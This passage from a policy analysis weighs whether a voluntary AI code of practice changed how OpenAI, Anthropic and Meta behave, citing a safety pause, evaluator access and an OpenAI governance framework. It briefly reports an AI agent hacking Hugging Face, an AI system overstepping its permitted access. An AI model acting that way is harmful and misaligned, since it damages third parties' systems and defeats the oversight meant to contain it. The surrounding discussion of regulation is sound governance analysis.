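OpenAI's pause is the clearest case of something other than the code prompting a developer to change its practices. After an AI agent hacked Hugging Face, the company stopped developing and testing its most advanced models for two weeks and tightened its security and monitoring, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had signed the code almost a year earlier. The code already required suitable safeguards throughout a model's life, but OpenAI evidently decided that its own weren't good enough only after they had failed.

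Anthropic's case is similar. Martino Lena recounts that it did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and that a few days later its chief executive promised to host independent evaluators inside the company. Withholding the model from one institute wasn't necessarily a breach of the code, since Anthropic may have satisfied the requirements with other evaluators. But its decisions about outside access probably would not have changed so much within a week if they had depended mainly on its signature.

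OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the best evidence that the code has had an effect, because the company wrote it partly to show how it meets the code. But documenting how existing practices match a new rule is a modest change. It could lead to larger changes if the AI Office holds OpenAI to what it wrote.

A more convincing test would use a measure that appears only in the code. For example, the code requires developers to give a regulator random samples of a model's answers from each relevant safety test, which neither the Act nor the California law requires. If the signatories provide these samples and Meta doesn't, the code is the most likely reason. The samples go into the Model Reports, so only the AI Office can make that comparison. It could publish the totals without revealing any company's secrets.
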